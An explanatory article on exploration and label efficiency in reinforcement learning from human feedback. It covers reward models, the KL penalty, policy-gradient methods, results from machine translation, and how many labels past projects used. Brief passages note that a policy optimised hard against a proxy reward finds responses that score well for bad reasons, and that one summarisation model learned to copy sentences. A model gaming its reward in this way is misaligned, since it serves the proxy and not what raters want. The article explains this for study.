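# Exploration and sample efficiency in training language models from human preferences

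## What are the actions, the environment and the reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It generates an answer by repeatedly drawing a piece according to these probabilities and adding it to the text. In RLHF, the model generates responses to prompts (questions or requests), people compare some of these responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that responses like the ones people preferred become more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to problems whose goal is hard to specify. Researchers first used it on simulated control tasks and Atari games, and began applying it to language models in 2019. RLHF became widely known in 2022, when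 OpenAI credited it in the announcement of ChatGPT.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and error, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and the physics of the room determines the next temperature. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy is the language model. It is less obvious what counts as an action, and the literature defines it in two ways.

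### One token at a time, or the whole response at once

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sets out the token-level description, in which each token is an action. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has generated so far, and each action appends one token to it. Suppose the prompt asks for a name for a grey cat, and the model generates "Ash", then a full stop, then the special token that ends a response. This episode has three actions. The first state is the prompt alone, and the second is the prompt followed by "Ash". Such a setup is called a Markov decision process, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

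The response-level description treats the same episode as one action. The model receives a prompt, picks the response "Ash." from the enormous set of possible responses, and receives one reward, which ends the episode. Theorists call this a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine. Each possible response is an arm, and the prompt is the context that affects how much reward each arm gives. Because raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt, the model in effect pulls two arms and learns only which of them did better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this variant by its usual name, the dueling bandit.

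Both descriptions assign the same probability to any response. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If the model gives "Ash" a probability of 0.02, the full stop 0.9 and the ending 0.95, the whole response has a probability of about 0.017. The two views differ in when the reward is given. People judge finished responses, so there is normally one reward, given at the last token. This suits the bandit view. Lambert explains that it is also why RLHF code almost never discounts later rewards, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. The judgement covers the whole response, so there is no principled reason to count some of its tokens for less.

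*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) points out that a bandit policy maps a prompt straight to a distribution over whole sentences, which ignores how the model builds them token by token. It proposes a reward for every token instead. Working systems tend to mix the two views. Rafailov and colleagues note that the usual pipeline learns its reward as if for a bandit and then optimises the policy per token, which they call "an interesting contradiction". For questions about exploration, the response is usually the more useful unit because the label applies to the whole response. The token view matters when a good response begins with a token that the model rarely picks.

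### What the environment consists of

Appending a token to a text has exactly one possible result, so a language model has almost nothing to discover that is comparable to the physics of a robot's environment. Its environment in RLHF therefore consists of the prompts, the text it has generated so far, and whatever supplies the reward, and the reward is the unknown part. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* identifies the deterministic dynamics as the main appeal of the bandit formulation, because they remove the need to explore how the world responds to an action.

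This makes text an unusually convenient place for trial and error in one respect. A program can present the same prompt a hundred times and collect a hundred different responses from an identical starting point, which, as Lambert notes, is far less natural with a robot. The reward is unusual as well. In classical reinforcement learning it is a fixed part of the environment that the designer cannot change, whereas in RLHF the designer builds it, by fitting a model to human judgements. (For mathematics or code the reward may instead come from a program that checks the answer, and then no rater takes part at all.)

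An episode may begin with a history of exchanges between a person and an assistant, followed by a new instruction, as in *TLCR* (2024). The history and the instruction together form one long prompt, and the policy generates only the next response. In this standard setup, the model's response does not affect the next prompt, whereas in a real conversation a user reads the response and replies to it. The user's reply comes from outside the model and cannot be predicted from the text alone. The user may be a person or, in training, another language model.

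### The standard pipeline

Most later methods are variations on the procedure that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in 2022. In outline:

1. Engineers take a model that has learned to continue text from the internet and fine-tune it on example prompts with good responses, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. This supervised start gives the initial policy. A frozen copy serves as the reference model.
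2. The model generates two or more responses to each of many prompts.
3. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. One such judgement is a label.
4. Engineers fit a reward model to the labels. It is usually another copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the score of a response.
5. The policy generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward the responses that scored well.

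In the last step, the reward model, rather than human raters, scores the responses, so the policy can train on a great many responses without new labels. Small practical details affect what the policy learns in this step. For example, training systems cap the length of a response, and a reward model gives unpredictable scores to text that is cut off in the middle. Lambert suggests scoring only responses that reach their end token and giving the others a fixed penalty.

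Developers also repeat the cycle. Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2, and Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many more stages, some of which do not involve preferences.

### From labels to rewards

A label says which response is better and gives no number, so step 4 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

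$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

If the first response's reward is higher by 1, raters prefer that response with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 88% when the difference is 2 and 95% when it is 3. Rewards of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as rewards of −2 and −3. A reward of 4 therefore means nothing on its own, and the most we can learn from labels is the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt.

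Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the labels come out as probable as possible. For each label the training program minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the response that the rater chose, $y_r$ the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma$ the logistic function from the formula above. If the reward model already puts the chosen response ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31 and the label changes little. If it has the chosen response behind by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the pull on the gap between the two scores is nearly three times as strong. Labels teach most where they contradict the current scores, and this matters when somebody has to decide which pairs to show a rater.

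The Bradley–Terry model makes a fairly strong assumption about people. It puts all responses to a prompt on a single scale, so it cannot represent a group of raters who collectively prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also treats disagreement between raters as noise around one true reward, even when the raters want different things. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right, but much of the theory of label efficiency assumes that it holds exactly.

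### The objective and the KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, the obvious goal would be to make the average reward as high as possible. In practice nearly all preference training subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

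Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts and the policy's responses. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. If training has made a response four times as probable as it was under the reference model, that response contributes log 4, or about 1.39, which reduces the reward by 0.14 when β is 0.1. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point, even where moving further would increase the reward. Implementations that work token by token usually spread the penalty over the tokens and add the reward model's score at the last one.

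The penalty has two justifications. First, the reward model is only a proxy, and a policy that optimises it hard enough finds responses that score well for bad reasons. Second, the penalty keeps some variety in the best policy's responses. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that the policy with the highest reward without the penalty is typically deterministic, and that a model trained only to maximise a safety reward would tend to avoid answering at all. The best policy under the penalty has a known formula in terms of the reward, β and the reference model.

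The penalty protects the model from a faulty reward, but it also hinders exploration because it penalizes shifts toward responses that were improbable under the reference model, some of which may be good.

### Three ways to update the policy

Three algorithms recur throughout the literature. They aim at much the same objective by different routes.

**REINFORCE** generates a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, obtains its reward $r$, and changes the model's parameters in the direction $(r - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $b$ is a baseline. This makes the response more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. A common baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the response that scored 6 has a baseline of 2 and an advantage ($r - b$) of 4, while the response that scored 1 has a baseline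 of 3.67 and an advantage of −2.67.

**PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) takes several such steps on the same batch of responses, typically up to four. To limit how much the model changes, it compares each token's current probability with its probability when the batch was generated. A token stops contributing to the update once this ratio has moved too far in the intended direction, often by 20%. PPO also trains a second large network to predict the eventual reward at each point in the text, which gives every token its own baseline.

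**DPO** (direct preference optimisation) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh responses. It treats $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ as the reward of a response and puts that into the Bradley–Terry loss, so that the policy learns directly from labelled pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

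The original derivation of DPO used the bandit setting. Rafailov and colleagues later derived the same loss from the token-level description, so using DPO does not require a particular definition of an action.

All three algorithms specify how to learn from responses, but not which responses to learn from. REINFORCE and PPO, in their basic form, use whatever the policy generates, and DPO uses whatever is in the dataset.

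### Offline and online training

In offline training, raters label only a fixed set of responses, typically ones that the reference model generated before training began. In online training, raters keep labelling new responses from the policy as it changes. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the online protocol as a series of rounds. In each round, a prompt arrives, the current policy generates two responses, a rater (a person or another model) labels them, the labelled pair joins the dataset, and the algorithm computes a new policy from all the data collected so far. Xiong and colleagues also study a hybrid setting, which starts with a fixed dataset and then adds online labels.

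The term "online" can be misleading because people use it in two senses. PPO against a frozen reward model keeps generating fresh responses, and Lambert calls that kind of optimisation online. Xie and colleagues call the same procedure offline when the reward model is trained on a dataset collected beforehand, since no new human judgements are collected. The second usage is more helpful for questions about labels, because generating more responses teaches the policy more about what the reward model scores highly but nothing more about what people want.

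### Exploration, exploitation and two kinds of cost

A learner that chooses its own data has to divide its effort between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means acting on what it already knows, in this case by generating the kind of response that has won comparisons so far. Exploration means trying something whose value is uncertain because the result may improve later choices. For example, suppose raters have mostly liked a model's bulleted answers to science questions. They might like a worked example better, but nobody will find out until the model generates one and someone labels it.

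A language model explores a little by default because it samples its responses at random. Xie and colleagues call relying on this randomness passive exploration. Active exploration adds a mechanism for finding informative responses, such as a novelty bonus or a rule that selects the response pairs whose labels would reduce uncertainty the most.

Exploration can use up two resources, and the first is labels. A label records which of two responses a rater prefers, so it carries at most one bit of information, and only if the learner considered both equally likely to win. If the learner already expected the first response to win with 73% probability, the maximum falls to 0.84 bits, and part of that reflects the rater's inconsistency. The rater has to read two whole responses to provide each label. According to Lambert, data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million kept many open research groups out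 of RLHF.

Sampling responses also takes computing, because every token requires a pass through the model. The reasoning models that Lambert discusses may use 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens on a single answer, which makes generation the bottleneck of the training run. The amount of computing can be large even when labels play a minor part. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, where much of the reward came from automatic checks.

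A method can sometimes use fewer human labels by generating more responses. For example, it might generate a hundred responses to a prompt, have a reward model sort them, and ask a person for one label, comparing only the two responses whose comparison would be most informative. DPO on an existing dataset generates no responses at all. "Sample-efficient" can therefore mean that a method needs few responses or few labels. Xie and colleagues use "sample complexity" for the amount of human feedback, and the ambiguity is harmless in their protocol because every round produces exactly two responses and one label. Once a reward model does most of the scoring, there may be thousands of times as many responses as labels, and a method that needs fewer of one may well need more of the other.

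## Why is trial and error so expensive in text?

Reinforcement learning had many of its early successes in games where the player chooses among a few moves. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and may do so several hundred times to produce one response that can be judged. There are far too many possible responses to try, and each one gets a single reward, which is a noisy guide to how the model should change. Generating the responses also takes a lot of computing.

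### The number of possible responses

The translation model in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) had a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. That allows $30{,}715^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, different sequences of twenty tokens, roughly the length of one sentence. Nearly all of them are gibberish.

A trained model gives almost all its probability to a tiny share of them, so the practical question is how often it happens to generate something better than its usual responses. Suppose that a particular kind of good response has a probability of 1 in 10,000. It takes 10,000 draws on average to get one. The chance of seeing at least one in $n$ draws is

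$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n,$$

which is about 0.16% for 16 draws, the number of responses per question that DeepSeek used when it trained R1-Zero. An even chance takes about 6,900 draws and a 95% chance about 30,000. At 300 tokens per response, 10,000 draws come to 3 million tokens for one prompt. A person who spent a minute on each response would need 167 hours to read them.

Training on many prompts helps somewhat. With 10,000 prompts and 16 draws for each, we would expect about 16 of these responses among 160,000. If the same improvement applies to all the prompts, the model may learn it from those 16 responses and apply it to the other prompts. But the updates from all the other responses can outweigh the updates from those 16.

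### Noisy estimates

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. When REINFORCE draws an option with reward $r$ and probability $p$, it raises that option's logit in proportion to $r(1-p)$ and lowers each other option's logit in proportion to $r$ times its own probability.

Suppose there are two options, A with a reward of 5 and B with a reward of 6, and each has a probability of 50%. Drawing A raises A's logit by 2.5 units, and drawing B lowers it by 3. The average change is −0.25, which is in the right direction because B is better. However, each draw moves the logit at least ten times that far, and half of the draws move it the wrong way. The learner has to average about 120 draws before the random error is as small as the average change.

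A baseline removes much of this noise. If we subtract 5.5 from both rewards, A's logit falls by 0.25 whichever option comes up. Real baselines never remove all of the noise, but they make a large difference. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to decide where tokens begin and end. It found that REINFORCE with one draw per text was too noisy to learn efficiently without a baseline that estimated how hard each piece of text was to predict.

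A baseline doesn't help with rare options, though. Averaged over many draws, the push on option $i$ is

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. The push is proportional to the option's own probability. Say the most probable token has a probability of 0.6 and a reward of 1, and the best token has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 2. Other decent tokens share 0.3 with a reward of 1, and the remaining 0.09 goes to tokens with no reward. The average reward is 0.92. The push on the most probable token is 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048 and the push on the best one is 0.01 × 1.08 = 0.011, so at first the mediocre favourite gains more than four times as fast.

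### The problem in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation ran into these difficulties before RLHF became common. They used reinforcement learning to refine models already trained on human translations. The reward was usually BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that gains in isolated experiments were hard to repeat over strong baselines. It also describes one team whose BLEU gains did not show up when people judged the output.

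Choshen and colleagues suspected that the reward had little to do with the gains. They first simulated a single token choice, using a model that was a list of 30,715 logits with starting values copied from a pretrained translation model. In the first setting, one target token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens earned 1, and all others earned 0. They ran this 100 times for 50,000 steps. In the second setting, every token earned 1, so there was nothing to learn, and they took a single step from each of 10,000 starting distributions.

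The most probable tokens gained probability even in the second setting, where the reward was constant. The average entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 2.9 to 2.85 after one step, although a constant reward changes the logits by zero on average. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, nine draws in ten pick the first token and raise its logit by 0.1, and one draw in ten picks the second and lowers the first token's logit by 0.9. The changes cancel in the long run, but most short runs contain only the small steps that favour the first token. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. With the informative reward, entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps, so the model picked the same token almost every time.

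Whether the target token, which had a higher reward than the others, became the most probable depended on its initial rank. It did if it started as the second most probable token. If it started third or fourth, it did not become the most probable within 100,000 steps. If it started lower than fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the estimated length of a real training run. This happened even with a noise-free reward and a learning rate about a thousand times the usual one, both of which are favourable conditions. Once the leading tokens have nearly all the probability, the model samples the target too rarely for its higher reward to matter.

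Choshen and colleagues then trained a full German–English system. BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with the real reward, and to 30.72 when every translation earned a reward of 1. When the pretrained model did not rank the correct token first, it ranked it fourth or lower about half the time, and training moved few of those tokens to the top. They concluded that reinforcement learning was likely to help only where the pretrained model was already nearly right, and that some of its apparent benefit came from a more peaked output distribution.

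Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, challenged the second conclusion. They pointed out that the earlier experiment gave feedback on the same kind of text that the model had already learned from, so there was little left to learn. In that situation they also found small gains, about half a BLEU point at most, but a constant reward gave almost none (34.12 to 34.13). They then took a model trained on one collection of texts and used rewards to adapt it to another:

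| Training on the new texts | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, rewards from 0 to 1 | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE, rewards rescaled so that some are negative | 23.50 |
| REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline | 24.53 |
| The same, with slightly less random sampling | 24.86 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on reference translations | 29.38 |

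Minimum risk training, a related method, compares several translations of the same sentence, so it uses more samples per update. The table shows that rewards matter when they contain new information. It also shows that adding a baseline alone improved plain REINFORCE by almost two points.

Raising the sampling temperature above 1 increases exploration by flattening the distribution, which makes unusual tokens more likely. On familiar text, training at a higher temperature moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks, which Kiegeland and Kreutzer take as evidence that low-ranked tokens can rise. On the new texts, however, a temperature of 1.2 lowered the score to 21.58, while 0.8 raised it to 23.82. Higher temperatures produce more unusual translations, and most of them are bad. A token that leaves the lowest ranks can also still rank far below the model's first choice, so the simulation's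 finding about third- and fourth-ranked tokens largely stands.

Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) tested whether a large vocabulary makes trial and error inefficient in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*. They translated four languages into English and cut the output vocabulary from 17,000–31,000 tokens to 1,000. Reinforcement learning then added 1.2 BLEU points on average, compared with 0.3 for the large vocabularies. But the models with small vocabularies started with lower scores and still finished below the others in every language (23.23 against 25.67 for German). A smaller vocabulary also splits each sentence into more tokens, so the model has fewer options for each choice but more choices to make.

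Their other approach kept the vocabulary but changed how the model represents it. If the last layer of the network represents two synonyms in nearly the same way, a reward for one also raises the probability of the other. Starting this layer from the representations in BERT, a pretrained language model, improved the results of reinforcement learning by 1.5 BLEU points on average, and keeping the layer fixed during training helped further. The difficulty of exploration therefore depends on how many options the model has to try separately, which is far fewer than the number of words in its vocabulary when it represents similar words in similar ways.

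### Why a pretrained model makes the search feasible

Vocabularies have grown since then, to about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4, yet reinforcement learning on language models has become routine, mainly because the models start out much more likely to produce acceptable text. A model that picks tokens uniformly at random from Choshen and colleagues' vocabulary generates a given acceptable sentence of twenty tokens about once in $10^{90}$ attempts. A model that gives each of the right tokens a probability of 0.5 generates it about once in a million attempts. At 0.7 it takes about 1,250 attempts, and at 0.9 about eight. Small improvements at each token multiply over the length of the response. Most prompts also have many acceptable responses, whose probabilities add up.

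A model that starts from random weights may never produce an output worth reinforcing. Kiegeland and Kreutzer note that all their methods would fail from such a start, because no translation would earn a reward above zero. Developers now add a stage of supervised training on text that resembles the behaviour they want, partly so that the model succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, argues that this stage largely takes the place of exploration, because developers supply examples of behaviours the model would not find on its own.

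Preference training can provide a learning signal even when every response would fail a pass-or-fail task, because a rater can compare any two responses and usually prefers one. But if neither is one of the rare better responses, the policy moves toward the better of two ordinary ones, and the training statistics don't show that it missed anything. Preference training also tends to reduce the variety of a model's responses, which makes rare ones even rarer.

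### One reward for a whole response

When a ten-sentence response wins a comparison, REINFORCE raises the probability of every token in it, including those in any sentence the rater disliked. Working out which parts earned the reward is called the credit assignment problem. *EP-GRPO* (2026) notes that giving every token the same credit penalises correct tokens in failed responses and rewards incorrect tokens in successful ones.

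Such errors average out only over many responses. Suppose that ten sentences contribute equally and independently to the reward. For any one sentence, nine-tenths of the variation in the reward comes from the other nine and is noise. Learning whether that sentence helped then takes about ten times as many responses as it would if somebody scored it separately.

### How much information does one reward carry?

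Some researchers have tried to express the cost of sparse rewards in bits. The best-developed version is in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines. In a policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE, the update after one episode is the advantage $A$ times the direction $S = \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$. The model generates the response before any reward arrives, so $S$ contains no new information about the unknown reward function $R$. Everything the update $G$ reveals about $R$ must come through the single number $A$. In symbols,

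$$I(G; R \mid h) \;\le\; I(A; R \mid S, h) \;\le\; H(A) \;\le\; \log_2 B.$$

Here $h$ is the history of training so far, $I$ is mutual information (how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another), $H$ is entropy and $B$ is the number of values the advantage can take. If the reward is either success or failure, an episode provides at most about one bit of information, however long the response is. In supervised training, by contrast, the model can learn from every token of the example.

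Schulman and his colleagues used this to predict that a model would need very little capacity to store what it learns from reinforcement learning. They trained models on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. Training a small add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as training the whole network. In supervised training on large datasets, small add-ons fell behind full training. The results fit the argument but don't show how many bits the model absorbed.

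In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord uses the same idea to compare RL with pretraining. He estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token during most of pretraining. A reasoning model that generates more than 10,000 tokens before learning whether it succeeded gains less than 0.0001 bits per token. The gap is smaller for chat responses because they are shorter. One bit for a 300-token response is about 0.003 bits per token, roughly a thousandth of the pretraining figure.

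An attempt's outcome also gives at most one bit, as a label does, and it gives less when it is predictable. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, an attempt gives 0.08 bits on average, and at 1 in 10,000 it gives about 0.0015. Dwarkesh Patel's blog post *bits per sample* calculates the information gained per unit of computing by multiplying the number of samples that unit can produce by the bits in each sample. Both numbers are low for hard tasks with long answers.

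This argument gives only a ceiling on how much a policy can learn from each episode, and a policy that never earns a reward learns nothing. Schulman and his colleagues also restrict the argument to policy-gradient methods, since a method that learned to predict its observations could learn more from each episode. Most importantly, as Ord acknowledges, some bits are more valuable than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining concerns the exact wording of unimportant text. If a pretrained model can already write both in prose and in bullet points, a single bit about which of them raters prefer could improve almost every response. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, which calls itself speculative, bases its explanation on this difference in value. It notes that reinforcement learning can produce clear gains in as few as ten steps, and that supervised training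 on the model's own successful answers works less well even though it draws a signal from every token.

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO, a form of REINFORCE that generates a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong produces no update. On mathematics problems, the researchers used a predictor to select prompts with an estimated success rate near 50%, where the outcomes carry the most information. The share of groups with mixed results rose by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting that used the standard learning rate. Accuracy rose significantly on only two of the six models in the main comparison, by 1.7 and 0.8 points, and the settings with the largest increase in mixed groups were not the ones where accuracy improved.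 Selection helped mainly where the available problems were hard for the model, so it shifted training toward easier ones. The number of bits in the outcomes is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model will learn.

In preference training, a reward model gives a score with many possible values. If the advantage had 256 levels, each response could provide at most eight bits instead of one. But these bits are about the reward model, and 50,000 labels still carry at most 50,000 bits about what people want, even if the policy generates ten million responses.

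### The cost of generation

Generating text takes longer than reading the same amount. A model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel, but it has to generate them one at a time because each token depends on those before it. Every pass also requires fetching the model's weights from memory, and the processor is idle for much of the time while they load. When the model generates many responses at once, they can share each fetch.

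The share of training time spent on generation depends on the setup. Singh and colleagues timed each stage for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and answers of up to 380 tokens. With plain GRPO, updates took 61% of the training time, more than generation. Generation often takes the largest share when reasoning models produce very long answers. Comparable measurements for preference training are hard to find, and the shares would differ because a reward model has to process every response and PPO also trains a second network.

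### Rewards for parts of a response

If the problem is that each response gets only one reward, the obvious remedy is to reward each part separately, using what are called dense or process rewards. People can supply these by judging individual steps, but this requires more human judgement, which is the scarcer resource. According to *EP-GRPO*, models trained on step-by-step judgements also generalise poorly to other subjects.

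A stronger model can also score every token. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a student model generates a response, and a teacher model scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token. The researchers trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used an estimated 50 to 100 times less computing.

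The comparison starts after the search is over, because the teacher already had the strategy that reinforcement learning had to discover. The paper also concludes that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing to find good behaviour and relatively little to learn it. Dense rewards from a teacher are of limited use when no teacher has the desired behaviour yet.

Without a teacher or more human judgements, the training program can estimate the value of each part of an answer by generating more text. Singh and colleagues cut each answer at five points and generated four continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reached the correct answer gave the value of the text so far, and the method credited each segment with the change in value from its start to its end. After the same number of updates, this method was 1.5 percentage points ahead of plain GRPO. However, the continuations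 made up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, the method completed 50 updates instead of 584 and ended 14.3 points behind.

Comparing at equal tokens is harsh because it counts the continuations, which are quick to generate in large batches and which the model never trains on. At equal training time, the deficit was 7.8 points. With one continuation per cut instead of four, it shrank to 2.2 points. The researchers also tried replacing the continuations with a small learned predictor. One version finished 0.7 points ahead at equal tokens but 0.7 points behind at equal time, because running the predictor took extra time.

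These results come from small models on problems with checkable answers, and other methods have done better. Singh and colleagues cite VinePPO, a similar method that reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. VinePPO used more continuations, and its models were already fine-tuned for the task.

*EP-GRPO* proposes using the log-ratio that DPO treats as a reward, computed for each token, as a signal that requires no additional text. The method combines this log-ratio with the reward for the whole response, which determines whether the token counts for or against. Singh and colleagues tested a similar log-ratio signal alone and found that the part of its update that varied within a response was unrelated to the direction that would improve accuracy (a cosine of −0.01, compared with 0.84 for the continuations).

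In preference training, a reward model fitted to the existing labels can also score each token. These scores may reduce the noise in each update and the number of sampled responses needed, but they add no information about what raters want.

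## How many human labels does preference training use?

New information about what raters want has to come from labels. Published projects have used from 700 to more than a million of them. Projects training simulated robots used the fewest, and those training general-purpose chat assistants used the most.

### From hundreds of labels to a million

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. With 700 labels per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari agents used 5,500 labels per game, with more mixed results. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and a reward model scored the rest.

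*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Raters saw four responses and picked the best. About 5,000 such choices were enough to make the model continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and the largest summarisation runs used 60,000. In the summarisation runs, raters kept receiving new responses as the model trained, which made it hard to check their work. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are easy to verify. The resulting model mostly copied whole sentences. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed the copying, since raters preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time.

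*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. The researchers sent these to raters in large batches and trained the raters closely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, for which about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36, and the whole dataset between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data.

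Developers of chat assistants then began collecting labels continuously. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic updated the reward model and the policy roughly weekly with fresh labels. Crowdworkers labelled helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and for harmlessness they also wrote prompts designed to draw out harmful responses (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than a million comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches that grew as more raters joined and gained experience.

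*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that used up to 200,000 labels, one per prompt. The labels came from a simulated rater, a model trained on human choices, rather than from people.

| Project | Year | Labels | Prompts and sampled responses | How the labels came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | 2017 | 700 per task | No prompts; short video clips | Better of two, during training |
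| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 2017 | 5,500 per game | No prompts; short video clips | Better of two, during training |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 2019 | 5,000 four-way choices | 2 million episodes | Best of four, before training |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 2019 | 60,000 four-way choices | 2 million episodes | Best of four, during training |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 64,832 | 1 million episodes | Better of two, in large batches |
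| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | 2022 | About 33,000 rankings | 33,000 prompts for labels, 31,000 for the policy | Ranking of four to nine |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | Over 1 million | Two responses per label | Better of two, in weekly batches |
| Asghari and colleagues | 2026 | 200,000, simulated | 200,000 prompts, two labelled responses each | A reward model chose between two |

One episode is one sampled response, so the style policies of Ziegler and colleagues trained on 400 responses for every human choice, and their largest summarisation policies trained on 33. Stiennon and colleagues used about 15 responses per choice.

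### What a label costs

Christiano and colleagues report that raters took three to five seconds to compare two clips. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent per label. The compute for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that further savings in labels would bring diminishing returns, because compute already cost about as much as the raters.

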